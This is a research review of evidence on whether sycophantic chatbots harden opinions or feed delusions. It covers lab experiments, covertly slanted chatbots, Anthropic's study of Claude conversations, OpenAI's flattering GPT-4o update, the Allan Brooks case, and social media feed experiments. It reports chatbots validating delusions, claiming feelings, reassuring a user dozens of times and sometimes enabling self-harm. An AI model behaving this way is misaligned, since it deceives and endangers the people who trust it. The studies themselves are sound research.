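The size of the effect depends on how Conlon and Schwardmann measured it. Three of the tasks were choices between two options, where random wavering alone can shrink the gap. When the researchers replaced those choices with how certain people were about them, overall convergence fell to 0.14, still clearly above zero. On the same measure, convergence in tasks with a moral side was only 0.07, which was too small to distinguish from no effect but also not reliably different from convergence in the other tasks.

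More sycophancy weakened the convergence in people's choices but did not push those choices apart. However, after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, people on opposite sides were each surer that their own side was right, a form of entrenchment that their choices alone would not have shown. They also became more certain of their decisions than people who had used the baseline chatbot, but not more accurate. After Conlon and Schwardmann adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the improvement in accuracy from the more sycophantic version shrank to 0.04 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

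### How slanted advice can bring two groups together

In one task, people receive $3 and decide how much to send to a stranger. The amount doubles, but has a one in ten chance of getting lost. Suppose 100 people lean towards generosity and would send $1.80 on average, while 100 others lean towards keeping the money and would send $0.60. The chatbot gives everyone five arguments for their own leaning and three against.

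In each group, say that 75 people feel encouraged and go 4 cents further in the direction they were leaning. The other 25 notice something they had overlooked, such as the doubling or the risk of loss, and move 60 cents the other way. The average change in each group, counted in the direction of its leaning, is then

(75 × 4 − 25 × 60) / 100 = −12 cents

The generous group now sends $1.68 and the other group $0.72, so the gap has fallen by one fifth, from $1.20 to $0.96. This is about the same proportion as in the experiment, even though three-quarters of these imaginary people became slightly more extreme.

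The real experiment can't show whether something like this happened. Participants gave only a leaning before the conversation, not an amount, so we can't count how many moved in each direction. The groups converged on average, but some people may have hardened in their views.

There is some evidence about why the groups' choices converged. They converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more checkable facts and, on tasks with a right answer, where it mentioned a number close to that answer. For example, one participant was inclined to take on many paid counting jobs but settled on 10 after the chatbot worked out that 20 would pay $5 for perhaps 20 to 40 minutes of tedious work.

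The length of the chat made no difference, which suggests that people were not just benefiting from time to think. Opposing arguments didn't seem to carry extra weight either. That counts against the idea, at least as a general explanation, that someone like Ruth learns more from three unfamiliar arguments for the bypass than from six familiar ones against it. Conlon and Schwardmann favour the theory that users expect some slant and correct for it. But these comparisons between conversations show only correlations, because the participants also influenced what the chatbot told them.

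### Other chatbots and other users

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic. 82.3 percent predicted that the chatbot would push people's choices apart, and only 10 percent expected convergence as large as the actual result. The survey drew attention to sycophancy just before asking for the prediction, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

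The result might be surprising because the baseline chatbot was unusually restrained. To check this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and versions of GPT-5.6. All gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but nearly three-quarters were less slanted than the baseline chatbot, and none was as slanted as the more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. This comparison covers only first replies to short messages about economic decisions, so it provides little evidence about how chatbots discuss a quarrel with a relative, or how they respond when they have months of stored memories.

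Users did not seem to want more flattery than they were getting. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. These differences are tiny, and the last difference could be chance. Users' preference for GPT-5.2 over the older GPT-4o was about three times as large.

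The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the rest, so heavy users were not more vulnerable.

Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity, and few of their tasks involved such subjects. People can change their estimate of a tax bill without having to justify it to their friends. The conversations also ended within four minutes, and the chatbot had no information from earlier chats with the person. On politics, Rathje and colleagues found no clear sign that an ordinary chatbot made people's views diverge, but they also found no convergence comparable to that in the economic tasks.

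### When the user argues back

People also influence the chatbot, which could make it disagree less over a longer conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence*, an October 2025 study of 266 Americans, measured how much both the people and the chatbot changed their positions. Each person received one of 50 debatable questions, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to start from the opposite view. Others debated a personalised version that also had their demographic details, a short self-description, their answers to related survey questions and their opinion on the topic. A comparison group read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web.

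| Group | Average change in the person's opinion | Average change in the model's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The changes are in points on a five-point scale. To measure the model's final opinion, the researchers gave it the transcript and asked it to rate its agreement with the proposal. The standard chatbot and its users began 3.46 points apart and ended 1.71 apart, mostly because the model's opinion changed. On average, it became more neutral but did not adopt the user's position.

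People who debated with a chatbot changed their opinions about as much as people who read a statement. Both groups changed by most of a point, although the paper concludes that human opinions barely shifted. The measure counts a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 4 to 3, so the averages don't show whether people's views softened or hardened. Because everyone met an opposing argument, the study also doesn't show what would have happened without one.

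Personalisation seemed to make both the chatbot and its users more flexible, but the evidence is thin. With groups of about 80 people, the personalised chatbot's extra movement could be due to chance, and its users' extra movement was even smaller. In six conversations with the personalised chatbot, the person moved so far that they and the chatbot swapped sides, compared with one conversation with the standard chatbot.

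The clearer result is that a chatbot instructed to disagree did not keep it up for long. A user who asks a chatbot to argue the other side may find that ten minutes later it mostly concedes. Participants noticed that the chatbot had moved closer to their views, but they reported a much smaller shift than the ratings indicated. A user could therefore think they had won the argument when the model had just given way easily, although the study did not find that people became more entrenched as a result.

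### Political knowledge, with a chatbot or a search engine

False or one-sided facts can harden a person's opinions, so several experiments have tested what people learn about politics from chatbots. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* randomly assigned people in two national surveys on crime rates and vaccine safety to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, and on the whole did about as well as Google users.

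Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and other organisations, ran a similar test with more topics in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They asked 1,147 people in Britain to judge whether statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 were true or false. Each person then researched two of these topics, using either web search or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and judged the statements again. Their answers on the other two topics showed how much judgements would have changed without the research.

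On the researched topics, belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by similar amounts with either tool. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes this as chatbots leaving people "better informed, not worse". The evidence that chatbots are as good as search is less firm than the title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper suggests. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 as negligible, but the actual difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.13. The overall benefit of doing research was only 0.26 on the same measure, so either tool could still have a modest advantage.

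In a second set of trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed about the issue. This made no detectable difference to what people learned. A flattering chatbot may be less able to mislead someone whose task is to check facts than someone who has come to talk about their opinions.

The trials also measured political views, but in a way that would miss an echo chamber. Luettgau and colleagues counted people as changing in "extremism" only if their answers crossed the midpoint of the scale. A person who went from mild to fervent support for stricter immigration rules would not have been counted, so the finding of no difference between chatbots and search does not show whether chatbots strengthen views people already hold.

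An experiment before California's November 2024 referendums provides better evidence of how confident people become after using a chatbot. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some voters a chatbot with access to the official voter guide and gave others the guide in its usual digital form. Chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. But this chatbot drew on an official text that covered each measure, and a general chatbot discussing gun control would not necessarily draw on a comparable source.

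### Closer together, or closer to the model?

Whether convergence is good depends on what causes it, even if people who agree more have less to quarrel about. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a right answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the baseline chatbot, so at least part of their convergence was towards the truth. The other tasks have no right answer to check against. If two people end up giving similar amounts to a stranger, they may each have understood the decision better, or they may both have deferred to what the chatbot presented as a sensible amount.

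Conlon and Schwardmann's average result cannot exclude the second possibility, homogenisation. The two sides moved by almost equal amounts, but "up" meant something different in each task, so the model could have pulled people towards its own answer by moving them up in one task and down in another, and these shifts could cancel out in the average. A better test would give different groups models with different leanings and see whether each group moved towards its own model's position.

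*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports an early experiment in which Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Participants tended to move toward a biased model's views even when those views opposed their party's usual position. For example, Republicans who talked to the liberal model supported a conservative policy less than Republicans who talked to the neutral one. Republicans who talked to the conservative model did not differ significantly from the neutral group. In that comparison, the model's disagreement changed people's opinions more clearly than its agreement did, which is the opposite of what an echo chamber would produce.

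The neutral model also had an effect, moving both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on liberal topics. Ordinary models may have a slant that influences users of both parties, but the trials by Luettgau and colleagues suggest another explanation. Their participants agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones after researching a topic, and the shift was about the same whether they had used a chatbot or a search engine. So the cause may have been the available information, the choice of statements or the act of looking things up, rather than anything specific to chatbots.

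People's views can all shift in the same direction and remain as far apart as before. They become more alike only if people who start further from the model's position move more towards it.

Even a model with a known political leaning may not move people in that direction on every subject. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model's average position can differ from its position on a particular topic. A model that is liberal overall might lean conservative on climate policy, and researchers who expected a liberal shift on that topic would then wrongly conclude that the model had no influence. Companies also replace their models often, so users might not be pulled steadily in one direction.

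### Influence over days and weeks

All these conversations were short, but many people use a chatbot every day. *Tailored to you* followed 992 people through five daily conversations about relationships. How competent and useful they found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use and less with personalisation. If people come to trust a chatbot more as they keep using it, a single session could understate its influence. But this trial had no group without a chatbot, and it mainly measured people's relationship with the AI and their willingness to seek advice, not whether their opinions hardened.

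In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a hidden slant over a longer period. They built a chatbot service on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to either keep the unmodified chatbot or get one that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The slanted chatbot was meant to mention the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or personal finances.

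At the end, some of the people who had used the unmodified chatbot also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. This allowed Velez and colleagues to compare weeks of subtle influence with a typical persuasion experiment:

| Type of persuasion | Shift towards the chatbot's side | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, over eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
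| Open, in one conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The hidden effect was so small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted chatbot had seen it mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to every version of the service, and the share rose to 60 percent by the end. Even then, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations.

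Rarity only partly explains the hidden persuasion's small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often, but did not change their minds more. A passing remark may simply not persuade much. In conversations where the chatbot raised basic income, its sentences on the subject came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open debate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) similarly found that, in Britain, GPT-4o told to persuade people was 41 percent more persuasive in a conversation than in a single written message.

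People partly noticed the hidden slant. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were somewhat less willing to keep using it, although they did not use it less during the study. A company that slanted its chatbot more strongly might persuade more people, but it would also risk losing more users.

These results make it less likely that a slight political slant in a popular chatbot is quickly making everyone think alike. They are less informative about slants that appear across many subjects at once, which would have more chances to influence people. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. On the other hand, they restrained the chatbot to avoid suspicion, and their participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion.

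The experiment also tested the reverse of an echo chamber, since the slanted chatbot always argued against the user. Weeks of agreement might have a different effect. A flattering chatbot can agree with whatever opinion the user offers, so it doesn't depend on a particular topic coming up. It would still rarely reinforce a user's views on basic income, because most people hardly ever mention the subject. It would have far more chances to agree with a person who complains about their sister every evening, but none of these longer experiments measured whether such a person became surer of being right.

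## Chat logs, case reports and surveys of real use

Surveys, chat logs and case reports cover conversations outside experiments, where people choose what to talk about and some talk to a chatbot for hours every day. They include the long and personal conversations that experiments mostly leave out. But researchers didn't assign these people to use a chatbot or go without one, so the records are better evidence of what happens than of why it happens.

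### How many people ask chatbots for advice

Columbia Magazine reports that roughly one in three American adults and nearly 20 percent of adolescents ask chatbots for personal guidance on subjects from relationships to depression. Estimates depend heavily on the question asked. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 24 percent of American adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16 percent had used AI for companionship. Among American teenagers, 13 percent reported using AI for emotional support in one survey, while 52 percent reported regularly using it for companionship in another.

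In Anthropic's data from December 2025, about 40 percent of conversations with Claude involved software development. Relationships, health, law and government, and society and culture each came up in less than about 8 percent. Political discussion would mostly fall under the last two, so it is probably a small part of Claude's use, though other chatbots attract different users.

These figures cover only chatbots, so they don't show whether people also hear other views from friends or the news.

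### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60 percent of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To protect users' privacy, language models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers worked from those ratings and from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

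The researchers define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects.

| What the conversation might distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
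|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Models sided with users much more often in laboratory tests than the rate of 1 in 60 conversations would suggest, even though that rate counts ordinary sycophancy about a minor point as a mild risk to beliefs. But the tests used questions that invited agreement, while a request to fix code gives a model little to agree with. Rates were higher where people had more at stake. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

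When Claude put a user's beliefs at moderate or severe risk, it usually validated what the user already thought and seldom invented facts. In one group of severe cases, people suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were spying on them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". More often, the belief at risk concerned another person's thoughts or feelings, such as whether a partner was being manipulative. Most of the conversations that put beliefs at risk escalated, and users rarely tested the ideas against reality.

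In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some said they had ended a relationship or confronted someone. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because people who act on a false belief may never mention it to Claude. The figure could also overstate Claude's influence, since someone who thanks a chatbot for confirming a suspicion may have been just as sure of it before.

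The ratings are also imprecise. Over 95 percent were within one severity level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so many could still be wrong. If the rating model wrongly rated 1 in 2,600 conversations as severe, half of the conversations it rated as severe risks to beliefs would be false alarms.

Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, which makes sense because someone who believes a false claim has no reason to complain about it.

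Risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't determine why. One possibility is that people had fewer other reasons to leave a rating as models made fewer simple mistakes.

The study also found that about a quarter of conversations showing moderate or severe dependence on Claude came from people whose other support was absent, estranged or rejected. Most came from people who had some human support, but with gaps. These users therefore usually have someone who could disagree with them, though the transcripts can't show whether they ask for that person's view.

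Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that companies may hesitate to publish unflattering results about their own products. Anthropic did publish some in this case, and Sharma and colleagues released their rating instructions so that others could repeat the analysis on different chatbots.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

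OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Its longer account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training reward for replies like those users had marked with a thumbs up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was generally true.

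Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI trusted the users' judgment over the testers' and released the model.

The retraining almost certainly caused the behaviour, which appeared with the update and stopped when OpenAI restored the old version. How much the thumbs-up reward contributed is less clear, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

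The episode provides much less evidence about the effect on users. Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different people and compare the results. Such tests could have shown whether a more flattering ChatGPT made people surer of their opinions, but OpenAI describes using them to measure ratings, preferences and usage, not beliefs.

### Three weeks with ChatGPT

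In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, Allan Brooks spent three weeks in a conversation that became one of the best-known cases of a delusional spiral. Brooks was a 47-year-old father in Toronto who ran a small business and had no history of mental illness.

Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain more about the number pi after his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about it. The conversation moved on to thought experiments, and Brooks came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula with almost limitless uses, including a levitation beam. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT also led him to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next.

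Brooks had doubts. He asked ChatGPT, "You're not just hyping me up, right", according to a summary of the case in a psychiatric review by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, which carries the New York Times report on the case. He finally broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, and then wrote to ChatGPT, "You literally convinced me I was some sort of genius."

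Brooks suspected the chatbot was flattering him, unlike the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' simulated spiral, but he asked that same chatbot about it. By then its context was full of its own enthusiastic replies about his discovery, while Gemini's contained only what Brooks chose to tell it. Luthra's models also criticised delusional claims better from outside the conversation.

The conversation lasted about 300 hours over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day, and ran to over a million words. No experiment comes close to this length. The case shows that a version of ChatGPT could reassure someone dozens of times that a delusion was real, even after OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering update. It can't show how often this happens, or whether Brooks would have developed another delusion without ChatGPT.

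### How people have collected cases

Most of the known cases come from the Human Line Project, a support group founded by Etienne Brisson. People find it largely through the news. The Pulitzer Center describes a man named Jim, with no history of psychosis or mania, who had a mental health crisis while talking to Grok. He came across an article about the group a few months later, after he had recovered.

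The group had collected stories from 22 countries, including accounts of 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, according to a March 2026 Guardian report that Irish Tech News quotes. It had documented 414 cases when Stephanie Hégerty investigated it for the BBC, according to Audience Intelligence.

A total like this depends on who hears about the group and is willing to come forward. It omits people who still believe their delusion, since they see nothing to report. It may also include people who would have become ill anyway. Psychiatrists' notes avoid some of these problems. Moore and colleagues cite a review in which Olsen and others searched a large set of these notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But this method covers only people who get psychiatric care and mention the chatbot.

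### Inside the conversations

Moore and colleagues obtained chat logs from 19 people, recruited through an online survey, journalists and the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and some with GPT-5. The researchers defined 28 features, such as suicidal thoughts or claims that the chatbot is conscious, and used Gemini 3 Flash to label every message for them. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of human readers 78 percent of the time.

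Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2 percent of their messages, and attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent. One chatbot told a user that his idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

The paper describes the conversations as saturated with sycophancy, reporting it in more than 70 percent of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80 percent in another. These figures overstate the amount of flattery because they include messages that simply summarise what the user has said, as a good listener would.

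After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. Affection may prolong conversations, or people who become affectionate may be those who would have talked longer anyway.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 percent of cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10 percent. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

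These logs can't show how common delusional spirals are, because Moore and colleagues left out any log without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Some of those users may get just as much praise and affection from a chatbot. If so, praise and affection alone would not explain the delusions.

### A shared delusion

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* ("madness of two") for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, suggest that a person and a chatbot can fall into a similar pattern. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him. He tells a chatbot, which has learned from human ratings to be agreeable, and it takes the suspicion seriously. To him, this sounds like confirmation from a well-informed outsider, so he returns with more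 confidence and more examples. With these in its context, the chatbot supports the suspicion more strongly in its next reply.

Two of the researchers are psychiatrists who have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The paper argues that some people are at higher risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and then have fewer conversations with people who might question their ideas.

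Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 short conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one of which played the user. Each copy's messages became more paranoid in response to paranoia in the other's. Because no real users took part, the study shows only that the model's replies can become more paranoid when a user's messages are paranoid.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* looks for the same loop in real conversations, with logs from 19 people recruited in much the same way as Moore and colleagues' participants. The researchers assumed that each delusional message raises the log-odds of further delusional messages, and that this effect fades as the conversation continues. They then estimated how strong each effect was and how quickly it faded:

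| Source of the influence | Who it affects | Strength at first | Turns until it halves | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot | User | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User | The same user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot | The same chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect was almost gone within a few turns. The chatbot's own earlier messages had a weaker effect at first, but it lasted longer and built up with each new delusional reply. On average, these messages roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional. If this is right, a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion may keep doing so mainly because of its own earlier replies, even if the user has stopped pressing the point.

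To test whether the chatbots influenced the users, the researchers removed that link from the model, and its predictions became clearly worse. So the chatbot's messages helped predict what the user would write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

But predicting one side's messages from the other's doesn't prove that either influenced the other. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour discussing the same imaginary invention, each one's messages will help predict the other's simply because the subject hasn't changed. The labelling may have added to this, since the program that labelled each message also read the three before it. The researchers acknowledge that only an experiment could settle the question, and that deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

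### Illness may come first

The main alternative explanation is that the person was already becoming ill, and the chatbot supplied the subject of their delusions. People have long had delusions about new technology. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 description of patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Radio and television later appeared in delusions without necessarily causing them. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that there isn't yet enough research to tell whether delusions involving AI are a new phenomenon or a new form of an existing one.

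Illness can also explain the long conversations. People in a manic episode sleep little, have grand ideas and want to talk about them, and a chatbot is available all night. Long conversations may in turn bring on illness, because losing sleep can trigger mania. In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre describes troubling cases as rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems. He says they also occur in people without such problems, typically after many hours of chatbot use, often at the expense of sleep, food and human company.

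The case study in *When the Loop Closes* shows how hard it is to separate a chatbot's effects from a user's mental illness. One of its authors, who has bipolar disorder, spent three days writing instructions for a chatbot, including a detailed description of the author's own psychology. Within 48 hours of finishing, the author was letting the chatbot make decisions and using its words to answer critics. This behavior stopped when someone interrupted the conversations, but returned briefly a few days later. The author had been free of episodes for five years, and a redesigned version of the instructions caused no such problems. But the author had also lost sleep while writing the first version, and had recovered after taking a sedating antipsychotic drug. The paper concedes that a mild manic episode could explain some or all of what happened.

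Cases like those of Brooks and Jim, who had no history of psychosis, count against the idea that chatbots affect only people who are already ill. They don't rule out a hidden vulnerability, because a person can be vulnerable to psychosis before having a first episode. According to Slashdot, the researcher Morrin prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" because it leaves the cause open.

The two explanations can both be true. In Dohnány and colleagues' account, the user often begins with an unhealthy belief, and the chatbot makes it stronger and harder to give up. An illness that would have stayed mild, or that a sceptical friend might have noticed early, could then become severe.

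### Rare events among a billion users

Even a very rare effect can harm many people when enough of them use chatbots. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day behaved as Claude did in their sample, about 76,000 of those conversations would put a user's beliefs at severe risk. One person can have many such conversations, so the number of people affected may be lower.

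If a chatbot had a billion users, to take a round number, and led one in 10,000 into a serious delusion, it would harm 100,000 people. At one in a million, it would harm 1,000, more than twice the Human Line Project's 414 cases. Those 414 people would be about one user in 2.4 million. The true rate could be far higher if most cases never reach the group, or lower if many of those people would have become ill anyway.

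A large number of cases doesn't prove that chatbots cause delusions. Suppose that 20 people in 100,000 develop psychosis for the first time each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, roughly in line with common estimates. Among a billion users, that would be 200,000 people a year. Many of them would probably talk to a chatbot while becoming ill, and some would leave transcripts of a chatbot encouraging their delusions.

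If chatbots raised the rate of new psychosis cases by a tenth, they would cause 20,000 more cases a year. That would be a serious public health problem, but the transcripts from those cases might look just like transcripts from people who would have fallen ill anyway. To detect the increase, researchers would need to compare how often psychosis begins in heavy chatbot users and in similar people who rarely use them, and check that the heavy use came first.

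## How chatbots differ from social media feeds

Experiments have found that social media feeds have smaller and less clear-cut effects than people often assume when they warn about chatbots. Their argument is that feeds have already shut users in echo chambers just by choosing posts, so a chatbot that writes agreeable text for each user could be worse.

Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 76 supported the idea of echo chambers on social media, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. The supporting studies mostly found clusters of like-minded users, such as Democrats who repost other Democrats. These clusters could form without feeds changing anyone's mind, because people who already agree tend to follow each other. Nearly a third of the studies linked echo chambers to polarisation, but Hartmann and colleagues caution that the evidence often shows only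 a correlation. They also think studies that find no echo chambers may be harder to publish. To find out how feeds affect opinions, researchers have to change some people's feeds and leave other people's alone.

### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let academics test several changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

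Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) began *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* by measuring what American users saw. The median user got 50.4 percent of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7 percent from ones that leaned the other way. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. These figures count everything those sources posted, including non-political posts such as holiday photos. Political posts made up only about 7 percent of the median user's feed.

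The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users. For three months, they moved posts from like-minded sources far down some people's feeds. These sources supplied 36.2 percent of what those people saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. They also saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. But they became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

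Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, including how extreme people's views were, whether they believed false claims, and how hostile they were towards the opposing party (affective polarisation). The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested Facebook's and Instagram's ranking software during the same election by giving some users a feed with the newest posts first. This changed how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Removing posts that other users had reshared didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

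These results don't rule out that feeds influence people's opinions. All three experiments took something away from people who had probably used the platforms for years, and opinions that a feed helped form may persist without it. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded posts instead of adding more, partly for ethical reasons, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when someone enters an echo chamber.

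### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A later experiment tested both directions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. At the time, X offered a feed of posts from followed accounts in date order, and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

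About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching it off for this group and of switching it on for the rest:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans, such as crime | +4.7 points | no clear change |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | no clear change |
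| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | no clear change |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | no clear change |

The last row suggests why the effects ran in only one direction. The algorithm promoted posts by political activists and showed posts from news organisations 58 percent less often than the date-ordered feed did. People who switched it on began following conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their date-ordered feed. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts. Something similar could explain why switching off Facebook's algorithm had no effect. But the people who had chosen the date-ordered feed were an unusual minority and may simply be easier to influence.

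The algorithm promoted conservative posts to Democrats as well as Republicans, so this differs somewhat from the echo chamber that Sunstein described. Only Republicans and independents seem to have shifted their views, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If so, the parties moved further apart on these issues, while affective polarisation and party allegiance stayed the same. Across all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on had a modest effect of 0.12 standard deviations, right at the limit of what the Facebook experiment could rule out.

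Another experiment on X changed the tone of the posts people saw. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 Americans install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without X's cooperation. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four of them.

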